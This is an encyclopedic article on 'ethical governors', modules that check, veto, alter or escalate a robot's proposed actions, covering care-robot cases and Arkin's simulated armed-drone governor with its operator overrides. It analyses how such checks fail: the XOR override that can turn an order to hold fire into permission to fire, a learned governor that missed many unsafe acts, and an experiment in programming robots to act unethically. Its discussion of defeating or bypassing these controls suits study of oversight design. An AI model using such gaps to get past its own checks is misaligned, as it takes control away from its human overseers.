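# Ethical governors: can a built-in module that vetoes or asks a human hold a machine to ethical constraints?

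## What an ethical governor is and what is asked of it

An ethical governor is a component of a robot or other autonomous machine that checks each proposed action against ethical constraints before the machine carries it out. It is separate from the part that chooses the actions. It blocks actions that fail the check, and in some designs it can refer a case to a human. Researchers have designed governors for armed robots, robot arms, care robots and conversational programs, but so far they have mostly built prototypes and simulations.

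The ethical governor takes its name from a part of the steam engine. In 1788 James Watt fitted his engine with a centrifugal governor, which had two weighted balls on a spindle that the engine turned. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage narrowed the steam valve; when it slowed, the balls sank and the valve opened again. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they borrowed the word for a device that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and keeps the robot within ethical bounds. Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology had built the first ethical governor, for armed robots.

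Unlike an ethical governor, Watt's device had only one quantity to regulate, engine speed, and the engine shaft transmitted it directly. An ethical governor in a care home has no direct measure of how wrong an action is. It has to infer what is at stake from sensor readings, records and speech before it can apply a constraint.

Most designs follow the same steps. A controller, the part that pursues the task, proposes an action. The governor gathers evidence about the situation and puts it into a form that rules can use, such as "the patient is awake", "she has refused twice" and "missing this drug is dangerous". It then applies its constraints to the proposal and permits the action, vetoes it, alters it or escalates. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main systems of the time and proposed a general version, in which several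 "evidential reasoners", each responsible for one ethical feature of the situation, feed a single "ethical arbiter" that decides. This split lets engineers verify the arbiter's logic separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

### One refusal, four outcomes

Machine-ethics researchers have worked for years on versions of a case in which a robot reminds a care-home patient to take a prescribed pill and the patient, a competent adult, refuses. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a version that ran on Nao, a humanoid robot. A physician enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to appear, and gives similar figures for the benefit. The robot then balances its duties to do the patient good, to prevent harm to her and to respect her autonomy. A learning program used cases that people had already judged to extract the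 principle that the robot should challenge a refusal when accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

On Nao, the principle selects the action directly. A governor is used when another component selects the action, and that component may be crude. Suppose the care robot's controller is built only to get pills swallowed. If it proposes a second reminder half an hour after the first, the governor permits it because no constraint forbids it.

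If the controller proposes crushing the pill into her soup, the governor responds with a veto: it blocks the action or replaces it with a harmless one, such as staying put. Some governors can only permit or veto. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, tested one on simulated tasks for a robot arm. A language model reads a description of the task, and the governor computes a risk score:

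R = 0.6 · p(unsafe) + 0.2 · (1 − max p) + 0.2 · Var(p)

Here p is the pair of probabilities that the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". Below a set threshold the arm runs the task; otherwise it moves to a safe pose. No human hears of it either way. (The last term is an odd choice. With two probabilities the variance is largest when the model is most certain, so it works against the middle term, which rises with uncertainty.)

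Now suppose the controller proposes six reminders an hour. A veto would leave the patient with none, whereas a governor that can alter actions cuts the number. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, define a filter of this sort. Among the available actions u, it selects the one that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + η · Ψ(u)

where u₀ is the controller's proposal, Ψ(u) adds up how badly u breaches each norm, weighted by importance, and η sets how heavily breaches count. Take a single norm, of weight 1, that allows at most two reminders an hour. With η = 8 the filter cuts six reminders to two. With η = 4 it stops at four, which is still a breach. Altering in this form is a compromise between the controller's aim and the norm, and the norm binds only if someone has set η high enough.

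A machine can also decline and offer an alternative. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate above its rated load, and one possible reply is to refuse and offer to bring a dolly. With the patient, the machine could offer to bring the pill with lunch. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems in their survey only vetoed or ranked the underlying controller's proposals, although several of the designers saw a need for more.

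Escalation means that the governor refers the case to a human and waits for, or acts on, the answer. For example, the robot messages the nurse, who knows that the pill made the patient sick yesterday and tells the robot to leave the patient alone. If the robot e-mails the nurse only to report what it is doing anyway, that is a notification.

Asking a human can itself be morally wrong, because the patient may not want the nurse told. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a governor handling the medication case. Their patient acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine, and the robot can report this at once to an off-site care worker, log it, or remind her again. They score an immediate report as equal to disobeying the patient. They score a log entry in favour of her autonomy, on the assumption that she meant to miss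 the dose. Similarly, Nao e-mails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

An override is a decision by the operator, the human who supervises the system in use, to reverse the governor's decision. For example, the nurse may let through a reminder that the governor blocked, or stop one that it allowed. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut instead use the word for the governor's own switch to the safe pose.

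### Approving and watching

The nurse may have to approve each action before the robot takes it, or she may watch and step in when she sees something wrong. Engineers often call the approving human "in the loop" and the watching human "on the loop". If the nurse is too busy to respond, a robot that needs her approval gives no reminder, but a robot that she only watches goes ahead.

Escalation combines the two arrangements. The robot acts alone on everything the governor passes and needs the nurse's answer only on what the governor refers, so the nurse's control is limited by how well the governor picks out the right cases. The routine review in Ramanayake and Nallur's set-up, where the care worker reads the robot's records several times a week, gives even less control. She can see past refusals, but she may learn of a dangerous one too late to act on it.

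### A separate module or trained values

Developers can also try to train the constraints into the component that chooses the actions, instead of adding a governor. With language models, they adjust the model according to human ratings of its answers or a written list of principles. If such training worked perfectly, the care robot would never propose the soup, and no second component would need to check its proposals.

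Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that a separate moral module is easier to inspect and correct than one trained function that covers both what the machine is trying to achieve and what it may do. With a single function, they say, nobody can find the grounds of a decision, a patient has nothing specific to contest, and a tester has to check the whole system at once. Their design, GRACE, has a moral module that works out from explicit reasons which kinds of action are permissible, a decision-making module that picks an action of a permitted kind, and a guard that blocks any other action. After a block, the guard can call for a new decision or propose alternatives. They illustrate the design with worked cases about an AI therapist and point to two proof-of-concept implementations, but they have not yet fully evaluated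 it or measured whether a separate module makes a machine behave better.

Explicit rules also take a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that fitting one rule-book governor for a self-driving car to local expectations would take nearly 200 rules, in several different orderings, and a nationwide public consultation to settle them. Learned behaviour adapts with less effort, but as they point out, nobody can guarantee that what the machine has learned is ethical. The two approaches also overlap more than the debate makes it seem. The robot arm's governor is a separate module, but a trained model alone determines what it treats as unsafe.

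### Dilemmas, hard cases and ways out of them

In a strict moral dilemma, every available option breaks a moral requirement that the other requirements don't cancel. In a hard case, one option is right but it is difficult to tell which. Most refusals of medication are hard cases at worst. If the pill is a vitamin, the robot should accept the refusal. If missing the pill could kill the patient, the right response depends largely on whether she understands the risk, whether she refused or forgot, and how many doses she has missed. Given those facts, one option may be clearly right.

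The story has to change to present a dilemma. Suppose the care home promised the patient that the robot would never report on her, and she accepted the robot only because of that promise. She is now in danger and too confused to choose for herself. Reporting would break a promise she relied on, but staying silent would abandon her. If the promise still binds the home even though the danger outweighs it, the home wrongs her whether or not the robot reports. Philosophers disagree about whether a requirement can still bind once it is outweighed.

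Machine ethicists often use the word "dilemma" more loosely. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), count a case as a true dilemma if two or more prima facie duties conflict. A prima facie duty is one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. They discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the doctor has left instructions to contact her about heavy drinking, the robot should contact the doctor and not pour the wine. On the strict definition this is at most a hard case, because the instruction settles which duty gives way. A machine that handles it correctly has shown that it can use a deciding fact that someone supplied.

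Resolving a dilemma means choosing an option and having a reason why it is right, or at least less wrong than the others. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, the reason comes from priorities that people have already chosen. Designers give the robot a "character", a set of numbers that specify how much weight to give autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk to accept. The governor breaks one of its rules only when both that character and an expert's recorded judgments of similar cases support doing so.

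A machine can also avoid the conflict. The robot could ask the patient on her first day whom it may tell, and then the care home would not need to make its rash promise. Dennis and Fisher similarly suggest that a home robot confirm that a smoker knows the dangers and then leave her to smoke. Arkin and colleagues treat holding fire as a permissible fallback for an armed robot, but in care, doing nothing is not a neutral fallback. A robot that does nothing about a refused pill puts autonomy above health, and Ramanayake and Nallur note that endless reminders eventually have the same effect. Jahn and colleagues describe a patient who tells an AI therapist where she is going to harm herself. A rule that protects her location stops the program from alerting anyone, so it does nothing until a human adviser corrects the rules.

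The governor can also pass the conflict on, usually by escalating it to a human. The nurse then faces the same choice, perhaps with better information, which can settle a hard case but not a strict dilemma. In GRACE, the moral module can also leave the choice to the decision-making module, the component that the governor is meant to constrain. If the patient adds that she does not want the therapist to intervene, the rules favour both reporting the danger and following her wish, and nothing ranks one above the other. The moral module then marks both as permissible, and the decision-making module may choose by its estimate of the risk or by its own task objective. *Robot Be Good* takes the stricter position that machines should make no autonomous decision in situations where ethicists disagree. That rule works only if the machine can recognise such situations.

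### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the robot logs the refusal, nobody reads the log for three days and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient, the robot, the care worker and the engineer who decided when the robot should report are all causally responsible, because their acts or omissions contributed. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and fair blame requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what was happening. A robot can therefore be causally responsible without deserving blame. Legal responsibility depends on the law in force, which can make a manufacturer or an employer pay without any finding that they behaved badly.

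Someone can easily owe compensation without being to blame. An employer may have to compensate for a harm even if no one had time to read the robot's log. Some harms may leave no human who meets the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Escalation complicates matters further, because once the robot messages a nurse about its refusal, she knows about it, whether or not she had time to think about it.

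People who want a governor to hold a machine to ethical constraints therefore need to answer three questions. The first is whether the module resolves dilemmas, or settles hard cases and avoids or passes on the rest. The second is whether it can recognise when a dilemma has arisen. Dennis and Fisher observed that published case studies mostly gathered evidence in very simple ways or supplied it ready-made, so these studies tested how the module ruled but not whether it could recognise a dilemma. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut did test a form of recognition, using written descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. Their model was right about 73% of the time and let through 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable acts, and a governor cannot veto an act or refer it to a human if it has not flagged it. The third question is who is responsible for the result when the machine did ask a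 human and got a hurried reply.

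## The first prototype: Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

The US Army paid for the first ethical governor. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that Arkin proposed the project to the Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier defence grants. His group spent the first year on an opinion survey, the second on design and the third on a demonstration. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the result as an artificial "conscience" that limits what an armed robot may do.

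In the survey, 56% of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, and 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion. Arkin's group wanted its robot to be able to refuse such orders, and the governor is the component that makes it do so.

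The full design has four parts. The governor checks each proposed use of force. "Ethical behavioural control" builds constraints into the routines that propose actions, so that fewer bad proposals reach the governor. An "ethical adaptor" takes weapons away from the robot after a strike goes wrong, and a "responsibility advisor" shows operators what they are authorising and records their acceptance of responsibility. Arkin's group programmed the governor, the adaptor and part of the advisor, and ran them in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions.

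### How the governor stores a rule

The governor keeps each rule as a record. This is the one that protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
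| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" is the military term for telling a legitimate target from everything else. The general format has one more field, a classification such as "proportionality", which sets the order in which the governor applies its rules. The system uses the descriptions to explain a veto to the operator. The governor works from the type, the activity flag and the logical form, which joins statements that are either true or false. The record doesn't define "proximity" or "cultural landmark", so other code has to decide whether those terms fit the situation before the governor can apply the rule.

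A long-term memory holds rules from the laws of war, and two people must approve any change to them. A short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, a mission's orders about where, when and against whom a force may fight. These orders add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone, and are the only source of obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies. If none does, the robot still may not fire unless at least one obligation applies. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this second condition lets the operator see in advance exactly what the robot may use force for, and that each shot can be traced back to people who wrote and accepted the order requiring it.

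The prototype uses "obligation" in an unusual sense, because the same attack can fall under both an obligation and a prohibition. The governor checks the prohibitions first and stops if one applies, so an obligation works like a permission that any prohibition overrides. In ordinary deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, an obligatory action cannot also be forbidden, and *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) repeats that principle.

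This ordering keeps the governor out of moral dilemmas, because it can always hold fire, and doing so never breaks a rule it enforces. But the governor has no way to weigh a prohibition against the lives that holding fire would put at risk. It would veto a strike on fighters in a cemetery whether they were burying a friend or about to attack a village.

### From sensor data to permission

In Arkin's governor, an evidence generator uses the robot's sensor readings, its proposed action, the mission map and any outside intelligence to produce assertions such as "the target is inside the kill zone" and "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these on an "evidence blackboard", a shared store that the rule interpreter reads. The generator rebuilds the evidence from scratch each time the controller proposes an action.

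The perception system also attaches a certainty to each label, such as "combatant", that it gives a target. Before the mission, commanders set the minimum certainty required for an attack. If the certainty is lower, the robot is not allowed to attack, although it could move to get a better look.

The governor then permits force only if the proposal passes all of these steps:

1. The robot has authority to use lethal force on this mission, a military necessity exists, and a human has assumed responsibility.
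2. The perception system has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition is true.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. There is a weapon and a release point whose expected collateral damage is acceptable for the stated military necessity.

If a proposal fails, the robot holds fire and continues its mission. When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor also reports which rule applied, so that the robot's planner or a human commander can change the plan. If the target has surrendered or been wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take him prisoner. In the 2009 algorithm, a separate damage routine handled a failure at the fifth step. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues changed the main algorithm to include an explicit instruction not to engage after such a failure.

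Let ρ be the proposed lethal response and P(ethical) the set of permissible ones. If ρ ∈ P(ethical), the governor passes ρ unchanged. Otherwise it vetoes ρ by substituting the null response, ø, or alters it to an acceptable alternative. The governor decides without waiting for a human answer, so it does not escalate, but it notifies the operator, who may then override it.

Missing evidence can keep the robot from firing under an obligation, but it can also keep a prohibition from stopping an attack. If the evidence generator fails to detect a convoy, the obligation to attack convoys stays false and the robot holds fire. If it fails to detect a cemetery, the corresponding prohibition stays false and the attack moves on to the next step.

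### The funeral in the cemetery

In both of the group's main demonstrations, a simulated drone flies a fixed route with orders to hunt enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The group set the drone's controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In the first demonstration, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator's assertions include that the target is in the kill zone, is discriminated, is a gathering of soldiers, and is close to a cultural landmark. The rule about cultural property prohibits an attack when the target is both discriminated and close to a cultural landmark. Both conditions are true, so the governor vetoes the attack. The drone resumes its route, and the system reports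 the reason for the veto to the commander.

The group based this scenario loosely on a real event. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated governor therefore made the same decision as the human officers, which is a reasonable first test of whether its logic runs correctly.

It is a weaker test of whether the machine can recognise an ethical risk. The designers had already decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and had put it on the map. None of the group's listed assertions mentions a funeral, and the veto does not depend on one. If the same mourners were in a field half a mile away, still inside the kill zone, this rule would not protect them. Someone who thinks the wrong lay in bombing a burial rather than damaging a graveyard would say that the governor gave the right answer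 for a different reason.

### The convoy beside the hospital

The second demonstration uses the part of the governor that estimates damage. The drone finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the order to attack enemy convoys creates an obligation to strike, so the governor must determine whether the drone can do so without causing too much damage.

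The answer depends on a number from 1 to 5 for the target's military necessity, meaning how important its destruction is to the mission. The prototype used this table:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
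| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The group set necessity at 2, so low collateral damage was acceptable. The damage routine starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, here the bomb, which the group rated at 90% against a small convoy. From the release points that would destroy the target, it discards any that would break a prohibition, including those that would damage the hospital. It then estimates structural damage and casualties for the rest and keeps the point with the lowest total, labeled "carnage" in the pseudocode. If that total is too high for the target's necessity, the routine tries a less effective weapon, and it fails if none is left.

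The drone found a release point for the bomb that spared both buildings, but it could not find one that was safe for everybody. The governor permitted the strike even though a bomb released from that point could still kill the people in the taxi.

The people near the convoy have different degrees of protection. The hospital patients are protected at every level of military necessity, because attacking hospitals is prohibited. The residents of the apartment building are safe only because necessity is low, since the table would permit high collateral damage at level 5. The taxi's occupants are already unprotected at the current level of 2, though they would have been safe at 1. Whoever enters the necessity level therefore decides whether the residents and the taxi's occupants are protected, and the governor can't check whether that level is right. The group called both the weapon figures and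 the table hypothetical.

The routine also stops at the first weapon that passes. The group gave the Hellfire missile a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, but a danger radius for civilians of only 20 feet, against 2,000 feet for the bomb. Because the bomb's expected damage was acceptable, the published routine would never evaluate the missile. The group says it follows Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to avoid aiming at civilians and also to try to reduce the harm to them as far as possible. The prototype adjusts where the drone releases its chosen weapon to reduce this harm, but it does not check whether the drone should use a smaller weapon that makes the mission less likely to succeed.

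### A score for guilt

After a strike, the adaptor compares the damage that the governor predicted with the damage that the robot and ground forces observe. If the observed damage is larger by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a variable called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues make clear that the robot does not feel anything. Criticism from an operator also increases guilt. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first, and at a maximum it loses the use of all of them until humans have reviewed the mission.

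In their example, a bomb kills two civilians and damages a building after the robot had predicted neither. The score is

Guilt = a · (β − θ)

where β adds up the weighted consequences of the strike, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and a shrinks the total for more important missions. In β, the two deaths count for 2 points, the underestimate of casualties for 50 and the underestimate of structural damage for 25. These weights are arbitrary placeholders, but the structure has a consequence of its own. The robot assesses the damage after every strike, but this self-assessment adds to the guilt score only if the damage is greater than predicted. If the bomb in the convoy case had killed the people in the taxi, as the governor had foreseen, the robot's own check would have added nothing.

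### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is the software that gets a human to assume responsibility, which the governor's first step requires. Arkin's group designed it partly in answer to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. The group thinks designers can solve this problem by explicitly assigning responsibility at each step before the robot is deployed. It also rules out learning during a mission, so that the robot follows the rules the operator accepted.

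In the prototype, an operator goes through five stages:

1. She enters her name, military number and the date of her last training, and a server checks them.
2. She picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved in advance.
3. The advisor shows her the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language, and she has to confirm each before she sees the next. After each one she gets related cases from the news, with the laws that apply.
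4. She does the same for any prohibition that has changed since her training.
5. She types her name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

The full design would also show her what ethicists had concluded about similar past missions, and she would have to confirm that she had read it.

The design also assigns some responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and to whoever translates them into a form the machine can use. In the convoy case, this would include the person who coded the table that permitted low collateral damage at level 2. The software cannot settle whether a typed name can make somebody responsible for what follows.

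### Overriding the governor

During a mission the operator can reverse the governor in either direction. The final permission to fire is the exclusive OR (XOR) of the governor's setting and the operator's override, which means that it is true when exactly one of the two is true:

| Governor permits fire | Operator overrides | Final permission | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The veto stands |
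| False | True | True | The robot can fire despite the veto |
| True | False | True | The robot fires as its orders require |
| True | True | False | The operator stops the robot |

The operator can stop the robot alone and at once, as with an emergency stop, but overriding a veto takes several steps. She first sees every prohibition that the attack would break, with an explanation, and checks each one off. A second authorised person, ideally her immediate superior, must then confirm with a separate coded message. The system logs the event and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

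XOR is a risky way to connect the two settings because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided, rather than always meaning "fire" or always meaning "hold fire". Suppose the operator stops an attack that the governor had permitted, and a moment later the governor detects a hospital and changes its own setting to false. If her override is still in place, the case moves from the last row of the table to the second, and her order to hold fire becomes permission to fire. The two-person check might catch this if the software applies it again whenever the governor changes its setting. Elsewhere the group describes the emergency stop as setting the permission to false, which would avoid the problem but differs from the rule in the table.

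Arkin and colleagues had doubts about letting a human override the governor at all. Their argument for allowing it comes from Walzer, who held that a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war, while the rights he violates are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden". That is a moral dilemma in the strict sense, and they insist that only a human may decide it. But they don't recommend using the override, and add that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. They write that the system could then err only by not firing. This would be true only if the governor never permitted an attack it should have blocked, but a drone could mistake farmers for soldiers and kill them without any override.

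Five years later, Arkin was still recommending that designers include overrides in both directions. A governor's vetoes bind everyone in the field unless the design includes the releasing override, which lets two people treat a veto as advice. The table in the group's paper calls the governor's vetoes "ethical recommendations".

### What the demonstrations tested

The demonstrations showed that the software can carry out its rules, which was worth establishing for a first prototype. Given the right assertions, it blocked the strike on the cemetery and found a release point within the limits the group had set for the convoy.

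But the simulation gave the governor the facts that would be hardest to get in a war, so the drone did not have to work out from camera images who was a soldier. Arkin's group called accurate discrimination a major assumption of its research. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues wrote that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass humans at it eventually. Arkin's 2014 slides list open research questions about nearly every step of the algorithm, including how to tell combatants from civilians, notice that a target has surrendered or is wounded, judge military necessity in the field and choose a proportionate weapon. The slides also list benchmarks for ethical machines as an open question, so at that point researchers had no agreed way to measure whether one governor was better than another.

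The test of the responsibility advisor was more limited. An experimenter played a naive user, logged in and tried to set up two missions. One was the cemetery scenario, and the other recreated a video in which the crew of an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, wounds one of them and then receives an order to kill him. In both cases the advisor displayed the relevant rules. For the cemetery, the rules obliged the user to fire on targets but prohibited him from firing on those near cultural property. However, the person reading them had helped to build the system, and a tired officer might click through the same pages without taking them in.

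Arkin and colleagues wrote that experiments were under way to test whether operators who used the advisor would follow the laws of war better than operators who did not. Arkin's final report, from September 2009, describes a prototype and a demonstration of the advisor but no trial with users. The publication list on the project's web page, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, contains no such study either. In 2014 Arkin still counted advisory systems for operators among the open problems.

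### Could such robots behave better than soldiers?

Arkin built the governor and responsibility advisor because he thought robots could behave more ethically in war than people do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that he does not expect a robot to be perfectly ethical on the battlefield, but is convinced that robots can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of. He bases his view of soldiers partly on a 2006 survey in which the US Army Surgeon General's office questioned soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent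 person.

Arkin gives several reasons to expect robots to do better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, even if the military loses the robot as a result. It will not fire out of anger or fear. It may one day have better sensors than a human, and it can combine information from more sources in the time available. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their misconduct, and that soldiers who know this might behave better.

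Arkin also thinks robots can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The argument about self-protection is the most convincing of these because it doesn't depend on better machine perception. A commander can decide to risk a machine where he would not risk a soldier. The argument about scenario fulfilment is weaker. Stress doesn't bias the governor toward an existing theory, but the governor classifies every situation using categories that its designers chose beforehand, so a program with no category for a funeral will fail to recognize one.

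The comparison also lacks an error rate for the governor to set against the 10%, because the governor has been tested in staged scenarios with correct inputs. The Army's survey measured how soldiers said they thought and behaved. In the same article, Arkin acknowledges that his first steps are "very preliminary" and that it is too early to tell whether they will succeed.

Arkin's later restrictions make the comparison harder still. By 2014, he wanted such robots used only for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. They were to work alongside soldiers rather than replace them, and only in wars between states, which ruled out counterinsurgency. But the survey data come from Iraq, the funeral and the Apache video both involve insurgents, and the misconduct he hoped to reduce was largely towards civilians in counterinsurgencies. Keeping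 the robots away from civilians is sensible, given how poorly machines could identify them, but it excludes most of the cases that made his argument attractive.

Elsewhere Arkin puts the claim more cautiously, as something that "may be possible". He favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons over a ban, to leave time for the research. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he estimated that ethical autonomy was still likely a decade or two away from use in battle.

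Arkin says the Defense Department gave him little or no feedback on the finished system. Researchers made more use of the idea. Arkin worked on a version for Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. His chapter for UNODA describes two projects by other researchers, one that uses deontic logic to extend the governor to new fields and a similar scheme in which an undersea vehicle checks its mission against constraints as it travels. The robot arm module that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested in 2026 is also called a governor and also sits between decision and movement, but it uses a learned risk score instead of written rules. It has no counterpart to Arkin's obligations or to the operator who accepts them.

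## Arguments over whether a rule-checking module can resolve a dilemma

Arkin's governor never faces a dilemma, because it can always hold fire without breaking any of its rules. But that depends on the rules his group chose, and critics doubt that such a module could handle a real conflict between duties. One critic is Andreas Matthias, whose earlier work on responsibility had prompted part of Arkin's design. His *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) calls the comparison with a steam governor "dangerously misleading". Several of his objections are about who controls the module and where its rules come from, and they apply even in easy cases.

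### An owner with something to gain

Matthias points to a clash of interests that the steam governor does not have. He said more about it when Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, interviewed him about moral war machines. Put together, the paper and the interview give roughly this argument:

1. A mill owner wants his engine to run at a steady speed, so he has no reason to defeat its governor.
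2. An army wants to win, and it can sometimes gain by doing what an ethical rule forbids.
3. The army pays for the ethical governor, writes its rules of engagement and keeps its code secret.
4. The army will therefore build in rules that favour its own side, and the governor will fail to control the robot when control matters most.

To support the second premise, Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that morality is supposed to let people decide impartially, and that impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy. The enemy has a strong interest in how the robot treats him but cannot read its program.

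A small change can also make a module of this kind act unethically. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2020) describes an experiment by the roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield in which one robot, standing in for a human, had to reach the correct one of two shells. A second robot watched its path and told it when it was heading the wrong way. The experimenters then programmed a competitive version of the second robot, which got to the goal first and kept the first robot out, and an aggressive version, which sent the first robot to the wrong shell. They concluded that it is just as possible to program a robot to be unethical as to be ethical.

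Still, the argument's premises don't fully support its conclusion. Many countries make haulage firms fit speed limiters to their lorries, even though the firms could often earn more if the lorries drove faster. The limiters work because someone outside the firm requires and inspects them. Matthias wants something similar for war robots, with independent developers, public code and democratic approval. He granted in the interview that a machine might act better in war than a human if all such conditions held, but he thinks they don't hold in the real world.

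This is a good argument against letting an army police itself, but a weak one against checking actions by rules. It also applies outside the military, since a care home short of night staff would gain from a robot that rarely disturbs the nurse.

According to Sharkey, Matthias also argued that the module is really an ethical advisor, because the military can adjust or override it when they consider military necessity to be high.

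Whether this makes the module an advisor depends on whom its veto is supposed to bind. The veto binds the robot's controller and a soldier acting alone, but two authorised people can override it. Removing the override would answer only half of the objection, because a commander could still get permission for high collateral damage by raising the convoy's military necessity from 2 to 5. The prototype's decisions would then be binding for the hospital but only advisory for the apartment building.

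### Law, orders and morality

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* also argues that the design confuses laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. A law of war comes from treaties and custom and binds both sides. Rules of engagement are orders that one side gives its own forces, and they may reflect tactics or politics. A moral rule, if valid, holds whether or not anyone has adopted it. The governor groups laws of war and rules of engagement together as ethical constraints. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) allow for a mission's rules of engagement within what they call the "ethical constraint set".

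Mixing laws with orders causes the most trouble when the rule is an obligation. An order to attack convoys enters the ethical constraint set only because a commander issued it, yet the governor treats an attack on a convoy as ethically required unless a prohibition applies. Arkin's group could fairly reply that its stated aim was compliance with the law, and that each rule's record includes its source, so engineers can keep laws and orders apart. Calling the module a legal governor would answer most of the complaint, but it would also mean admitting that the module adds nothing when the law permits an attack whose morality is still in doubt, as with the people in the taxi.

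Matthias gave Reisener and Lehr an example of how rules of engagement can be poor moral guidance. The Kosovo rules that Arkin reproduces protect civilians and civilian objects from attack, but they also list enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory as legitimate targets. Matthias reads this as including airliners. If he is right, the two rules conflict over any such plane.

Arkin's program would not get stuck in this case. It checks prohibitions first, so the rule that protects civilians would take precedence, provided the robot recognised the plane as an airliner. That priority comes from the programmers, not from the text of the rules. Rule-checking modules usually handle conflicts this way, by applying a ranking that someone set beforehand.

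### Refusing an order and refusing the rules

Matthias also objects that a governor cannot question the program somebody installed in it, whereas a soldier can refuse an immoral command. He regards this kind of autonomy as "a key ingredient of moral agency" (quoted by Sharkey). In the interview, he recalled people who saved lives under the Third Reich by disobeying orders, and soldiers in the Arab Spring who would not fire on their fellow citizens. He thinks programmable robots would have made both episodes much worse.

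Arkin's governor blocks any order that breaks a rule in its memory. If it were loaded with the laws of war and given accurate facts, it would block every order to shoot prisoners, whereas no army can guarantee that its soldiers would always refuse. But it has no way to reject the rules it is given, and the regime in Matthias's first example would have loaded different ones. The laws of war may not have applied in his second example, because they cover armed conflict and not the policing of protests.

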